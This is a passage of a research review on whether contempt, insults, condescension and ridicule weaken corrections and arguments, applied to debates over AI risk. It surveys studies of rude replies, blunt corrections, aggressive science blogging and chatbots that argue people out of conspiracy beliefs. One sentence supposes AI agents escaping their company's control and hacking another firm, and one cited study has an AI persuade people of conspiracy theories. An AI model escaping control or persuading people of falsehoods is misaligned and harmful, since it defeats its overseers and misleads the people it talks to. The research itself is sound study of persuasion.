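Nyhan (2021), one of the effect's discoverers, writes in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that later research strongly suggests such effects are "extremely rare in practice". In an earlier experiment that he and Reifler ran with the researchers behind the large replication, correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan also complains that journalists took the 2010 results to mean that every correction is counterproductive.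 In February 2026 the Logic of Science blog post *Is the “backfire effect” real?* was still arguing with people who treat backfire as inevitable.

Nyhan thinks false beliefs survive largely because corrections wear off and other people keep repeating the falsehood. After Barack Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, fact-checkers examined some articles from untrustworthy websites, but only 3% of the people who read one of those articles also read the fact-check.

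Effects faded more slowly in experiments than after the release of Obama's birth certificate. When Guess and Coppock questioned people again at least ten days after the minimum-wage and death-penalty experiments, the effects were smaller but still there. In the experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who had seen corrections three weeks earlier still believed the false claims much less, by more than one standard deviation, than people rating them for the first time. But people were campaigning on television about Obama's birthplace, and no one was doing so for the claim, used in those experiments, that Marmite contains meat. AI risk has vocal advocates on both sides, so the effect of a single argument about it will probably fade more like that of the birth certificate.

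People who accept a fact don't always change the opinion that seems to depend on it. Opponents of the death penalty moved about one point on whether it deters crime, but their support for it moved only about 0.2 points on a similar scale. Supporters moved about 0.7. Many people oppose executions for moral reasons, and evidence about crime rates gives them little reason to reconsider. Nyhan and Reifler describe similar research in which telling Americans how many immigrants live in the country did little to change their attitudes toward immigration. But Nyhan also cites research on climate change in which people who became more convinced that it is happening also became more supportive of action.

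One reason for the gap is that people can accept a fact and change what they blame for it. A skeptic might believe that AI agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control and hacked another firm, and conclude only that OpenAI is careless. That skeptic would answer a survey question about the incident correctly but give the same estimate of the chance of human extinction as before.

### Disagreement without contempt

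None of these experiments tested the effect of contempt, such as calling participants gullible or asking what was wrong with them. The correction that seemed to double conservatives' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction read like an ordinary news report. Guess and Coppock showed people graphs, research summaries and videos. Swire-Thompson and colleagues printed "This is false" under each false claim, followed by two or three sentences of explanation and a reputable source.

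Telling people "This is false" is about as blunt as a correction can be, and it worked. So an advocate who plainly tells a skeptic that they are wrong about AI has little reason to fear that disagreeing will entrench them. If mockery does entrench people, the contempt must be responsible, because disagreement alone rarely does.

These findings are less reassuring about committed skeptics such as Pinker, because the participants were students, paid survey-takers and members of the general public, and they answered in private.

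Guess and Coppock suspected that corrections might backfire where opposing sides routinely insult each other. People in such a fight may stop trusting any argument from the other side, and new evidence could then drive them further apart. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) offers a little support for this. In one experiment, some participants were given reason to doubt a correction denying that a sports arena had caused a government deficit. They then relied more on the false explanation when they answered in their own words. One reasoned that since "they" denied it was the arena, it probably was the arena. The finding is fragile, because the backfire was absent when the same people answered on rating scales. If it holds up, speakers who lose listeners' trust by sneering at them may strengthen the belief they are arguing against.

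## Experiments that add insults to the same argument

If contempt entrenches people, adding insults to a correction should make it less effective. Communication researchers have tested this with arguments about milk, vaccines, genetically modified food and climate change, keeping the argument much the same and varying how rude the speaker is. Readers nearly always think less of a rude speaker. Whether they also believe the argument less is harder to tell, partly because few of the researchers asked them about their beliefs.

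### Raw milk

In *Do the right thing*, Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020) showed 610 paid online participants a simulated page of Twitter posts. One post claimed that pasteurizing milk "kills the nutrients in raw milk". About a quarter saw the post with no replies. The rest saw two other users reply that pasteurization doesn't destroy the nutrients, and one added that it prevents illness. Both replies linked to a US health agency.

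The first reply began "This isn't true" in the neutral version, "I know it can be super confusing" in the affirming version, and "Oh come on, don't be stupid" in the insulting version. In the insulting version, the second user explained that pasteurization protects everyone, "even idiots like you".

Participants then rated their belief in the claim about nutrients on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more belief. People who saw no reply averaged 4.22. The average was 3.11 after the neutral replies, 3.31 after the affirming ones and 3.15 after the insulting ones. The neutral replies therefore lowered average belief by 1.11 points and the insulting ones by 1.07. This is strong evidence against a backfire effect in this audience, because people who watched a stranger call someone an idiot still moved toward the stranger's view.

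All of these people were bystanders. The user who posted the claim was invented, so nobody could ask how the insult affected him. The bystanders also had little reason to feel insulted on his behalf. Those who saw no correction averaged close to the middle of the scale, and fewer than 2% of people in a survey of the American Midwest had drunk raw milk in the past week. The bystanders are more like the indifferent public than like readers who admire Pinker. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that rudeness may matter more on emotional or partisan subjects.

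The insults were mild by Twitter's standards. Participants rated the rude replies 4.08 out of 7 for incivility, compared with 2.81 for the neutral ones. They also rated the insulted person's original post as ruder when rude replies followed it (3.55, compared with 3.05 when there were no replies), although the post was the same every time.

### Rude comments under news stories

Masullo and Kim (2020), in *Exploring “Angry” and “Like” Reactions on Uncivil Facebook Comments That Correct Misinformation*, showed 873 Americans news stories containing a mistake, with comments underneath correcting it. One story was about President Trump's health care plan. When the corrections were rude, readers thought less of the comments and the people who wrote them, but they found the news story just as credible as before.

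An earlier experiment with 416 people compared rude and polite comments that either corrected a mistake or repeated it. Readers found polite comments more credible than rude ones, and corrections more credible than repetitions. There was no sign that rudeness hurt credibility less when the comment was a correction.

In some comparisons, rude corrections also made Masullo and Kim's readers dislike the opposing political side more. This reversed when other users had given the comment an "angry" reaction. Readers may have taken the reaction as disapproval of the comment, which would fit the theory that onlookers look to each other to decide whose view has low status. But the result didn't appear consistently, so it could be a fluke. The researchers also had trouble writing clearly rude comments. In their first two pretests, people rated the supposedly civil and uncivil comments about the same.

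An older experiment, reported by Mother Jones (2013), tested a subject closer to AI. Researchers had 1,183 Americans read a balanced blog post about the risks of nanotechnology, followed by either civil or rude comments. The rude comments polarized readers. Those who had thought the risks were low became surer of that, while those who had thought they were high came to see them as higher. This suggests that name-calling can polarize a debate over a new technology. It doesn't show whether a rude speaker persuades fewer people, because the commenters were arguing with each other rather than making a single case.

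### Blunt corrections of the person who was wrong

Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, studied people who receive corrections. They showed 2,228 Americans true and false headlines and asked which they would share. The 1,589 people who chose to share a false headline then imagined getting a public reply. Half saw a blunt reply that began "No way do I believe this article", and half saw a hedged one that began "I'm not sure about this article". Some replies also explained that the story came from a website that makes things up on purpose.

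Neither reply insults anyone, so this tests bluntness, not ridicule. People rated the blunt reply about 0.3 SD more aggressive and thought slightly less of its writer. But they were about as likely to say they would answer it, and they reported changing their minds by about the same amount. The extra explanation made no clear difference either.

Participants also wrote how they would reply, and a separate group rated these replies. The raters judged that participants accepted the hedged correction slightly more readily, by about 0.1 SD, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants who did well on short reasoning puzzles argued back slightly more than others, but they also accepted the correction more, by a larger margin. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade a skilled reasoner.

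Martel and colleagues warn that their estimates were imprecise and that they haven't shown that style makes no difference. The experiment also had no uncorrected group, so it can't show how much either reply persuaded people. Participants knew the reply was fictional, whereas other researchers have publicly corrected real Twitter users.

### Scientists and bloggers who write aggressively

Yuan, Besley and Lou (2018) studied aggressive science blogging in *Does being a jerk work?* because many scientists do it and "we know little about its effects". Yuan (2017) based two experiments on real blog posts in a dissertation, *Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles*.

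The first version was addressed "To dumb parents who do not vaccinate their children". It called such parents weak-minded and their children "walking biohazards". Yuan removed the insults to make a neutral version, then wrote a polite one that counted "our closest friends" among the people misled by bad information. All three versions said that vaccines don't cause autism and explained how vaccinated people protect others. 288 parents of young children each read one version.

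The second post, "Anti-GMO Alarmists are Misinformed Idiots", defended genetically modified food. Yuan made neutral and polite versions of it in the same way and tested them on 416 people who shopped for groceries and followed science or health news.

Readers rated the quality of the message, meaning how believable, convincing and logical it was, and how likable they expected the writer to be. These are the averages on seven-point scales:

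| | Insulting | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: quality of the message | 4.88 | 5.54 | 5.74 |
| Vaccines: likability of the writer | 3.43 | 4.27 | 5.19 |
| Modified food: quality of the message | 3.87 | 4.91 | 5.17 |
| Modified food: likability of the writer | 3.02 | 4.56 | 5.07 |

Compared with the neutral version, the insults lowered the writer's likability by about 0.6 SD in the vaccine experiment and 1.0 SD in the food experiment. They lowered the message's perceived quality by about 0.4 and 0.6 SD, respectively. The polite version made the writer more likable than the neutral version did, but had no reliable effect on the message's perceived quality.

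The vaccine post mocks people who doubt what most experts say, while the food post mocks people who think a technology is dangerous, which is closer to ridiculing people who warn about AI. The insults hurt both writers. They hurt the defender of modified food more, possibly because readers began with a much lower opinion of modified food (3.6 out of 7) than of vaccination (6.0). This explanation is a guess, because the articles and the readers also differed in other ways.

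Insults lowered ratings even when the writer was presented as an expert. Yuan told some readers of the food article that it was by Dr. Alex Johnson, a food scientist at a world-renowned university, and others that it was by Mr. Alex Johnson, a father of three. Insults cut the rating of the scientist's message from 5.02 to 3.64, and of the father's from 4.78 to 4.12. The scientist's larger loss could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to think that insults would hurt a distinguished AI researcher's message less than a blogger's.

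Yuan explains the penalty with expectancy violation theory. People have a rough idea of how a scientist or blogger will behave, and they mark down one who behaves worse than that. In both experiments, readers who found the style out of place gave lower ratings, and statistically this accounted for the style's whole effect on how they rated the quality of the message. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Yuan measured violated expectations partly by asking whether the writing was "appropriate", and people who dislike an article will tend to call it inappropriate whatever they had expected.

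If the theory is right, insults should backfire less for a writer known for them than for one known for courtesy. Torres Vera's *Do climate change communications need more…* describes two experiments on climate change that give this some support. In one, people read a blog article about California's water shortage, and the harsher version included the line "Face the damning facts, people!" Readers who found the harsh style out of place became less willing to take actions such as signing a petition. Where it didn't violate expectations, it could make people more willing to act. But the overall results were mixed, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign whether the style surprised a reader. People who aren't bothered by swearing about the climate may be more committed to begin with.

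*It's Global Warming, Stupid* (Yuan and Lu, 2020) tested aggressive climate blogging on 423 people and measured whether they intended to do anything for the environment. More aggressive writing provoked more reactance, as reactance theory predicts, but liberals responded more negatively than conservatives. Identity-protective cognition would predict the opposite, since most people in the United States who doubt climate change are conservatives. Conservatives may have had weak intentions already and little room to lower them, or people may dislike abuse more when it comes from their own side. The vaccine experiment offers some support for the second explanation. The insulting and polite versions differed in how far they departed from parents' expectations, and this difference was largest among the parents most in favor of vaccination. If the same holds for AI, an advocate who mocks skeptics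 risks annoying people who already agree.

Other experiments also found that aggression made the speaker look worse. *Talking aggressively about GMOs?* (Yuan and Besley, 2018) reports two experiments, with 229 and 268 people, in which participants liked an aggressive scientist less and judged the message to be of lower quality. *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) examined scientific debates about health, in which one speaker might refer to "methodological mistakes" and another to "really dumb methodological mistakes". The aggressive speakers seemed less trustworthy and their information less credible.

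### Calling a scientist sloppy or corrupt

Insults might still be useful to a speaker if they hurt the other side more. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured the damage to the other side. They gave 439 students, and then 199 other American adults, invented or obscure scientific claims, so that nobody would have firm views about them. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with an attack, and readers rated how strongly they favored or opposed each claim on a six-point scale.

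| What readers learned about the scientist or the research | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The research had a methodological flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A company with a stake in the result had paid the scientist | 0.59 | 0.83 |
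| The scientist had fabricated data in earlier work | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Attacks on competence ("sloppy") lowered support by only about 0.1 SD both times. Neither fall was reliable on its own, but their similarity suggests that there may be a small real effect. Attacks on honesty or motives lowered support by 0.4 to 0.65 SD, about as much as, or more than, pointing out a real flaw in the research.

This makes some sense, because readers had only the scientist's word for the claim, and his word is less reliable if he has fabricated data before. In the AI dispute, readers can in principle weigh the evidence and arguments themselves, but most don't have time. The results suggest that, for those readers, calling a skeptic stupid is much less effective than saying who pays him. The same goes for attacks on people who warn about AI. The theory that AI companies talk about extinction to hype their products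 attacks their motives, and so did Pinker's remark that his critic was trying to make a career out of warning people. Such an accusation could persuade readers whether or not it is true, since participants had no way to check what they read about Dr. Martinez.

These experiments presented the attack as a plain statement of fact and didn't attribute it to an angry rival. Barnes and colleagues didn't ask what readers thought of the attacker. A campaigner who accuses a skeptic of corruption might damage both the skeptic's claim and the campaigner's own reputation.

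### Harm to the speaker and harm to the argument

Readers can dislike a rude writer and still be persuaded. Someone who reads the insulting replies about milk can think the writer is a jerk but still accept the claim, because they can trust the health agency named in the reply instead of the writer.

A speaker's bad reputation weakens an argument more when the argument depends on the speaker's judgment. Alexander's point that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 doesn't depend on his judgment, since anyone can try both. But if he gives his own estimate of the chance of human extinction, readers have to decide how much to trust his judgment, and those who have just seen him enjoy the thought of Pinker squirming may trust it less.

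*Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (Till, November 2025) reports an experiment with 470 adults, most of whom watched an influencer dismiss medical science. Below the video, some saw critical comments that gave facts, some saw personal attacks on the influencer, some saw both, and some saw no comments. People tended to find the factual comments the most informative and trustworthy, but none of the comments changed the video's effect on trust in scientists or attitudes toward research. Most participants already liked science, so the video itself had little effect for the comments to counter.

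The next table compares what happened to the speaker's own case and reputation. A dash means that there is no result to compare.

| Experiment | What the ruder version added | Belief | Credibility of the message | Opinion of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bode and colleagues | Insults | No clear change | – | – |
| Masullo and Kim | Incivility | – | Lower | Lower |
| Martel and colleagues | Bluntness only | No clear change | No clear change | Slightly lower |
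| König and Jucks | Aggressive wording | – | Lower | Lower |
| Yuan, vaccines | Insults | – | Lower by 0.4 SD | Lower by 0.6 SD |
| Yuan, modified food | Insults | – | Lower by 0.6 SD | Lower by 1.0 SD |
| Yuan and Besley | Aggressive wording | – | Lower | Lower |
| Till | Personal attacks in place of facts, or alongside them | No clear change | Tended to be lower | – |

The experiments that added insults and found no loss of belief were mostly not the ones that found a loss of reputation. Bode and colleagues didn't ask what people thought of the rude users, and Yuan didn't ask whether parents changed their minds about vaccines. Concluding that rudeness hurts the speaker but not the argument therefore requires comparing tweets about milk with blog posts about vaccination.

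The middle column is also ambiguous. Readers who dislike a writer may call the article unconvincing to express that dislike, even though it changed their view of vaccines. Or the low rating may be accurate, and the article persuaded them less. A researcher could find out which explanation is right by asking readers about vaccines as well as the article.

### Would these experiments have noticed a modest cost?

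With about 150 people in each group, Bode and colleagues had at least an 80% chance (the power researchers usually aim for) of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.32 SD or larger. That is about half a point if the SD of people's answers was 1.5 points, which is typical for a seven-point scale. The neutral correction moved people by only 1.11 points, so insults could have removed a good part of its effect without the experiment reliably detecting it.

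The observed difference between neutral and insulting replies was only 0.04 points, which is somewhat reassuring. But allowing for chance, and assuming the same SD, insults could have weakened the correction by as much as 0.38 points, or about a third of its effect. They could also have helped by 0.3 points. On a second question, about whether raw milk is safe, the neutral and insulting groups both averaged 2.74. But the correction had moved people by only 0.28 points on that question, which is less than the margin of error, so we can learn little from the tie. Bode and colleagues advise people to correct others in whatever tone feels comfortable. Their data rule out the possibility that insults cancelled most of the correction's effect on bystanders, but are too imprecise to show that insults do no harm.

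The other null results on belief also have limits. Martel and colleagues had nearly 800 people on each side of their comparison, enough to detect a difference as small as about 0.14 SD, but they tested bluntness rather than personal attacks. Till's experiment included personal attacks, but with fewer than 100 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more.

An experiment on arguments about AI would probably need more people than the one on milk, because nobody can settle the question of AI risk by linking to a health agency. Suppose a civil argument raises people's estimates of AI risk by 0.3 SD and mockery halves that, as in the example with 46 and 43 points. An experiment the size of the one on milk would detect the 0.15 SD difference about one time in four. To get 80% power, researchers would need about 700 people in each group. A single AI debater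 can argue with that many people, and researchers can make its tone condescending or polite.

Small experiments can easily detect the damage insults do to a speaker's reputation because it is large, between 0.6 and 1.0 SD in Yuan's two experiments. Most of these experiments would have missed a drop in belief of 0.1 or 0.15 SD. They would also have missed readers who gave up, because participants had to finish the survey to get paid, and Yuan excluded anyone who couldn't remember which side the author was on. Outside an experiment, a parent who sees "dumb parents" in a headline can close the page before reaching the explanation of how vaccines work.

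## Experiments with AI debaters whose tone is changed

Most participants in the experiments on insulting posts were onlookers or readers. Testing how contempt affects its target requires arguing with people who firmly hold a view, answering their own reasons for holding it, and condescending to only some of them. Human debaters do this badly because they get tired or annoyed and probably argue differently when they are being rude. A chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations, and a researcher can change its tone by editing only one sentence of its instructions.

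Since 2024, psychologists have run experiments that vary how chatbots argue, mainly with people who believe conspiracy theories. Most of these experiments removed the chatbot's warmth or evidence. The experiments most relevant to this question made the AI condescending. They are also the least documented, because one of the researchers described them in an interview before his group had written them up.

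### The original debates

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds of typed conversation, and they rated the statement again. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

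Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. In the second of the study's two experiments, belief fell by 19.4%, compared with 2.9% in the control group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024). (The study's data page, *Data from* (2024), which gained new files in September 2026, puts the number of believers in the main analyses at 2,044.)

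These are large effects for a short conversation. Costello and his co-authors suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general, since two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. But politeness may also have helped. A Nieman Lab reporter who read the conversations was struck by how polite the AI was, and by how polite most of the participants were in return. If politeness produced most of the effect, an advocate who sneers would lose most of it, however good the arguments were.

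### Taking away the warmth or the evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 1,290 believers and eight versions of the conversation. Two of the versions only changed how the researchers measured belief, and they gave much the same result as the standard one. These are the other six:

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
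|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 |
| Short | Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Debate | Told participants that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Open about its aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No evidence | Told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

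The inform-only and short versions removed most of the AI's charm but were no less effective than the standard version. Another model rated how much the AI's opening messages tried to build rapport and find common ground, and both versions scored more than one standard deviation below the standard version. The short version also used about half as many words.

When it used no evidence, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories and sympathy. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged people's feelings and asked them to think of those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. This had about a third of the standard effect. Some of that effect may not be persuasion, because in a follow-up experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs.

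So warmth was neither necessary nor sufficient. But with about 130 people in most groups, Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. The inform-only version could have reduced the effect by as much as 3.7 points without their noticing. A chatbot that leaves out pleasantries also isn't insulting anyone. Even the debate version changed only the introduction that participants read, not the AI's instructions.

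The version that was open about its aim is relevant to reactance because people who know that someone wants to change their minds have more reason to feel pushed. It did slightly worse than the standard version, though the loss could have been anywhere from zero to 6 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a clearer drop. Among 1,500 people discussing policy issues, disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade reduced persuasion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale and made the chatbot seem colder and more manipulative. Merely labeling it as an AI made no difference.

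In the follow-up experiment, with 903 participants, Costello and colleagues compared a full conversation with a single message that answered the person's own reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and 11.8 after the message. This is somewhat encouraging for people who write to skeptics, as long as they first find out what each skeptic thinks.

### How much information the debater supplies

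It may be unusually easy to argue people out of conspiracy theories. David Rand, a professor at Cornell and co-author of these studies, told The Wall Street Journal that most of these theories are so implausible that the truth makes more sense to people once they hear it. His example was the claim that jet fuel can't melt steel beams. Steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, so the beams didn't need to melt.

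Arguments about AI risk have no such easy answer. They are more like arguments about government policy, which participants discussed in most of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared AI models with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, across 18,978 text conversations. The AI moved people's views on British policy questions by about 14 points out of 100, compared with 8 for the debaters.

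The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation on average, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, and their sense that it understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

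Longer and faster replies may help in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the claims themselves did the persuading. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows more starkly that claims don't have to be true to persuade, with experiments in which researchers had an AI argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Winning people over with many factual claims is therefore very weak evidence that an advocate on either side of the AI debate is right.

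### Beliefs tied to identity

Identity-protective cognition predicts that evidence will do little to change a belief that a person's group holds. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* with 1,224 Americans who endorsed such theories, including the claim that Jewish families manipulate world events. They instructed the AI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding.

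Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control group, about as much as for conspiracy theories in general. One participant's belief that Jews control the media fell from 89 to 20 out of 100 after the AI listed major media companies that Jews don't own. People who started with an unfavorable view of Jews also rated them 7.3 points more favorably afterward. The conversations worked less well on the quarter of participants who believed the most antisemitic theories. About five weeks later, roughly half of the immediate change in belief remained.

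Rabb and colleagues also tested the effect of a verdict without an argument. One group chatted about working from home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. Their belief fell only about 4 points more than the control group's. Labeling a belief this way is similar to calling someone a "denier", though milder, and in this study it neither backfired nor had much effect.

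Claims that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen are tied to party loyalty. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed such claims. One version of an AI debater tailored its arguments to the information people cited, and another to their values. Both reduced belief by similar amounts, and more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong did. Belief fell most among the firmest believers, though they also had the most room to change. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that facts raised Republicans' trust in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 SD, with similar gains among the politically engaged, and that the effect was still present two weeks later.

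A thesis on the same subject, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, seems much less encouraging, because most of its participants finished with about the same views they had started with. The results may conflict less than they appear to, since an average can fall by 10 points when a minority of people change their views a lot and the rest hardly change theirs. In the standard version of the 2026 conspiracy experiment, about one in six people who had thought their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking the opposite.

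Belief fell even among people who said their theory was very important to how they understood the world, by an average of 8 points across the versions that used evidence. This is the best evidence so far that committed believers respond to arguments, and it gives some reason to think committed AI-risk skeptics could too. But participants answered in private, as in the correction experiments, so we can't tell from these results how much the fear of losing face holds back a skeptic like Pinker.

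### A supposed human expert

People may react differently to an AI than to a human advocate. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had an AI argue with 955 people, about half of whom believed a conspiracy theory and half some other claim that experts reject. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5, with no reliable difference between the AI and the supposed expert. However, in their comments afterwards, only 45% of the people who had talked to the "expert" clearly thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI.

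Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different answer. Their 554 participants disliked COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory related to the pandemic. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought they were arguing with an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought people wouldn't lose face in front of a machine. Instead, participants found the AI less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom and self-image. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers dropped 87 people who realized the supposed human was an AI, and those who remained may have been more trusting.

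### A condescending AI and a condescending expert

Rand described the condescension experiments in the same Wall Street Journal interview. His group made the AI affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. Condescension made the AI "somewhat less effective" at reducing conspiracy beliefs, but only when people knew it was an AI. When the researchers told people they were talking to an expert, a condescending tone changed their minds just as much, but it made them less interested in talking to the expert. Rand advised against insulting people or yelling at them, because "it just shuts the conversation down."

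Rand gave no sample sizes, effect sizes, or examples of what the AI wrote. If the groups were as small as those in *Just the Facts*, condescension could have reduced the expert's persuasive effect by several points without anyone noticing. He also didn't say how he measured interest. People may have quit the conversation early, or finished it and ticked a box saying they wouldn't want another.

The contrast between the AI and the expert could also be due to chance. Suppose condescension reduced the AI's effect by 3 points and the expert's by 1, each with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Only the AI's reduction would exceed its margin of error. But the difference between the two reductions would be 2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so the experiment wouldn't have shown that condescension reduces an AI's effect more than a human's.

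If the contrast is real, expectancy violation theory could explain it. People expect chatbots to be polite but have met plenty of arrogant experts, so only the chatbot's condescension surprises them. Or people may already feel threatened when an AI argues with them, as Ballot and colleagues found, and condescension makes them feel more so.

It would also matter whether the condescending AI gave as many facts as the polite one, since a model that spends three sentences belittling someone may leave out an argument. The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* describes an experiment on political debate in which researchers told GPT-4 to be respectful or sarcastic, then checked that its arguments matched their instructions. Counting the factual claims in those arguments would also be useful.

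Taken at face value, the result for the expert fits poorly with the theory of source derogation, because these people wanted less to do with the speaker but were persuaded anyway. Perhaps they could judge the evidence without trusting its source, as readers of the insulting replies about milk may have done.

### Counting the people who leave

Condescension can still reduce persuasion if it leaves the argument just as convincing but drives people away. Assume for now that people who leave a conversation don't change their minds at all. Then

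average change across everyone = share who stay × average change among those who stay.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An advocate starts conversations with 1,000 AI-risk skeptics. If the advocate is polite, 60% stay to the end, and those who stay raise their estimate of the risk by 5 points. The average change across all 1,000 is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. If the advocate is condescending, only 40% stay. They also raise their estimate by 5 points, so the average is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Condescension reduces the average effect by a third, even though those who stay are persuaded just as much. To match the polite advocate's average, the condescending advocate would have to move the remaining listeners by 7.5 points.

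Paying people to finish hides this loss, as it did in the experiments on insulting posts. In the eight-version experiment, fewer than 3% of the believers who began the conversation failed to give a final rating. If 97% of people stay whatever the tone, both advocates score 4.85 points, so condescension appears to do no harm.

Boissin and colleagues had a much higher dropout rate, losing 47.5% of people in the expert condition and 42.7% in the AI condition, although the expert wasn't condescending. If everyone who stayed moved by 10 points and everyone who quit didn't move, the average change would be about 5.3 points for the expert and 5.7 for the AI. In a similar check, the researchers also counted everyone who quit as unchanged and still found no reliable difference between the two conditions.

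Comparing only the people who stay can even make condescension look better than politeness. Suppose half of the 1,000 skeptics are open-minded and would move by 8 points if they stayed, while the other half are settled in their view and would move by 2. Politeness keeps 60% of both groups, so the people who stay move by 5 points on average. Condescension keeps 60% of the open-minded group but only 20% of the settled one. The people who stay then move by 6.5 points on average, because three quarters of them are open-minded. A researcher who looked only at them would recommend condescension, but the average change across all 1,000 skeptics is 2.6 points with condescension and 3 with politeness.

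People who leave may also change their minds, and the average has to include those changes. In the first example, if the 60% who walked out on the condescending advocate each lowered their estimate by 1 point, the average change would drop from 2 points to 1.4.

Nobody has published figures on how an AI debater's condescension affects persuasion. The closest experiments are in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. When people saw a chatbot as politically biased, it persuaded them less, and their stated willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again fell by a modest 0.2 SD.

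Willingness to come back matters because the effect of one conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An advocate who wants to change a skeptic's mind for good will probably need several conversations, and some people may drop out each time. If 60% stay each time, 36% remain after two conversations and 22% after three, compared with 16% and 6% if only 40% stay each time.

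## Experiments with ridicule and satire

Ridicule, unlike the chatbot's condescension, is usually meant to be funny. Laughter may draw attention, lower the target's status, or make onlookers afraid of being laughed at next. Many people who use ridicule say that it works. *Are We Right about How Effective Mockery Is?*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that they do it because it is fun and use its supposed effectiveness as an excuse. The post predicts that more people will say mockery works on others than will say it works on themselves.

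Researchers have tested ridicule with a debunking speech and with television comedy about climate change. They have also tried humorous replies to hateful posts on Twitter.

### A conspiracy speech and three replies

*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) is the study people cite most often in favor of ridicule. The participants, 813 Hungarians recruited from an online panel in fall 2014, listened to an invented four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews secretly control the world, that bankers exploit Hungary and that the European Union oppresses the country. They then rated their agreement with eight statements on these themes, and their total scores could range from 8 to 88.

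Next, each person heard one of four recordings, chosen at random. The rational reply pointed out logical flaws in the speech and countered it with figures. The ridiculing reply pointed out the same flaws but made fun of people who believe such things, mentioning believers in "Lizard Men". The empathic reply was an appeal for compassion toward the groups blamed in the speech, and compared the treatment of Jews with that of the early Christians. The control group heard a weather forecast. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

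| Recording | People analyzed | Fall in belief after hearing it | Gap from the forecast group afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 172 | 0.13 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Ridiculing | 178 | 0.11 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Empathic | 186 | 0.05 SD, could be chance | 0.10 SD, could be chance |
| Weather forecast | 173 | None | – |

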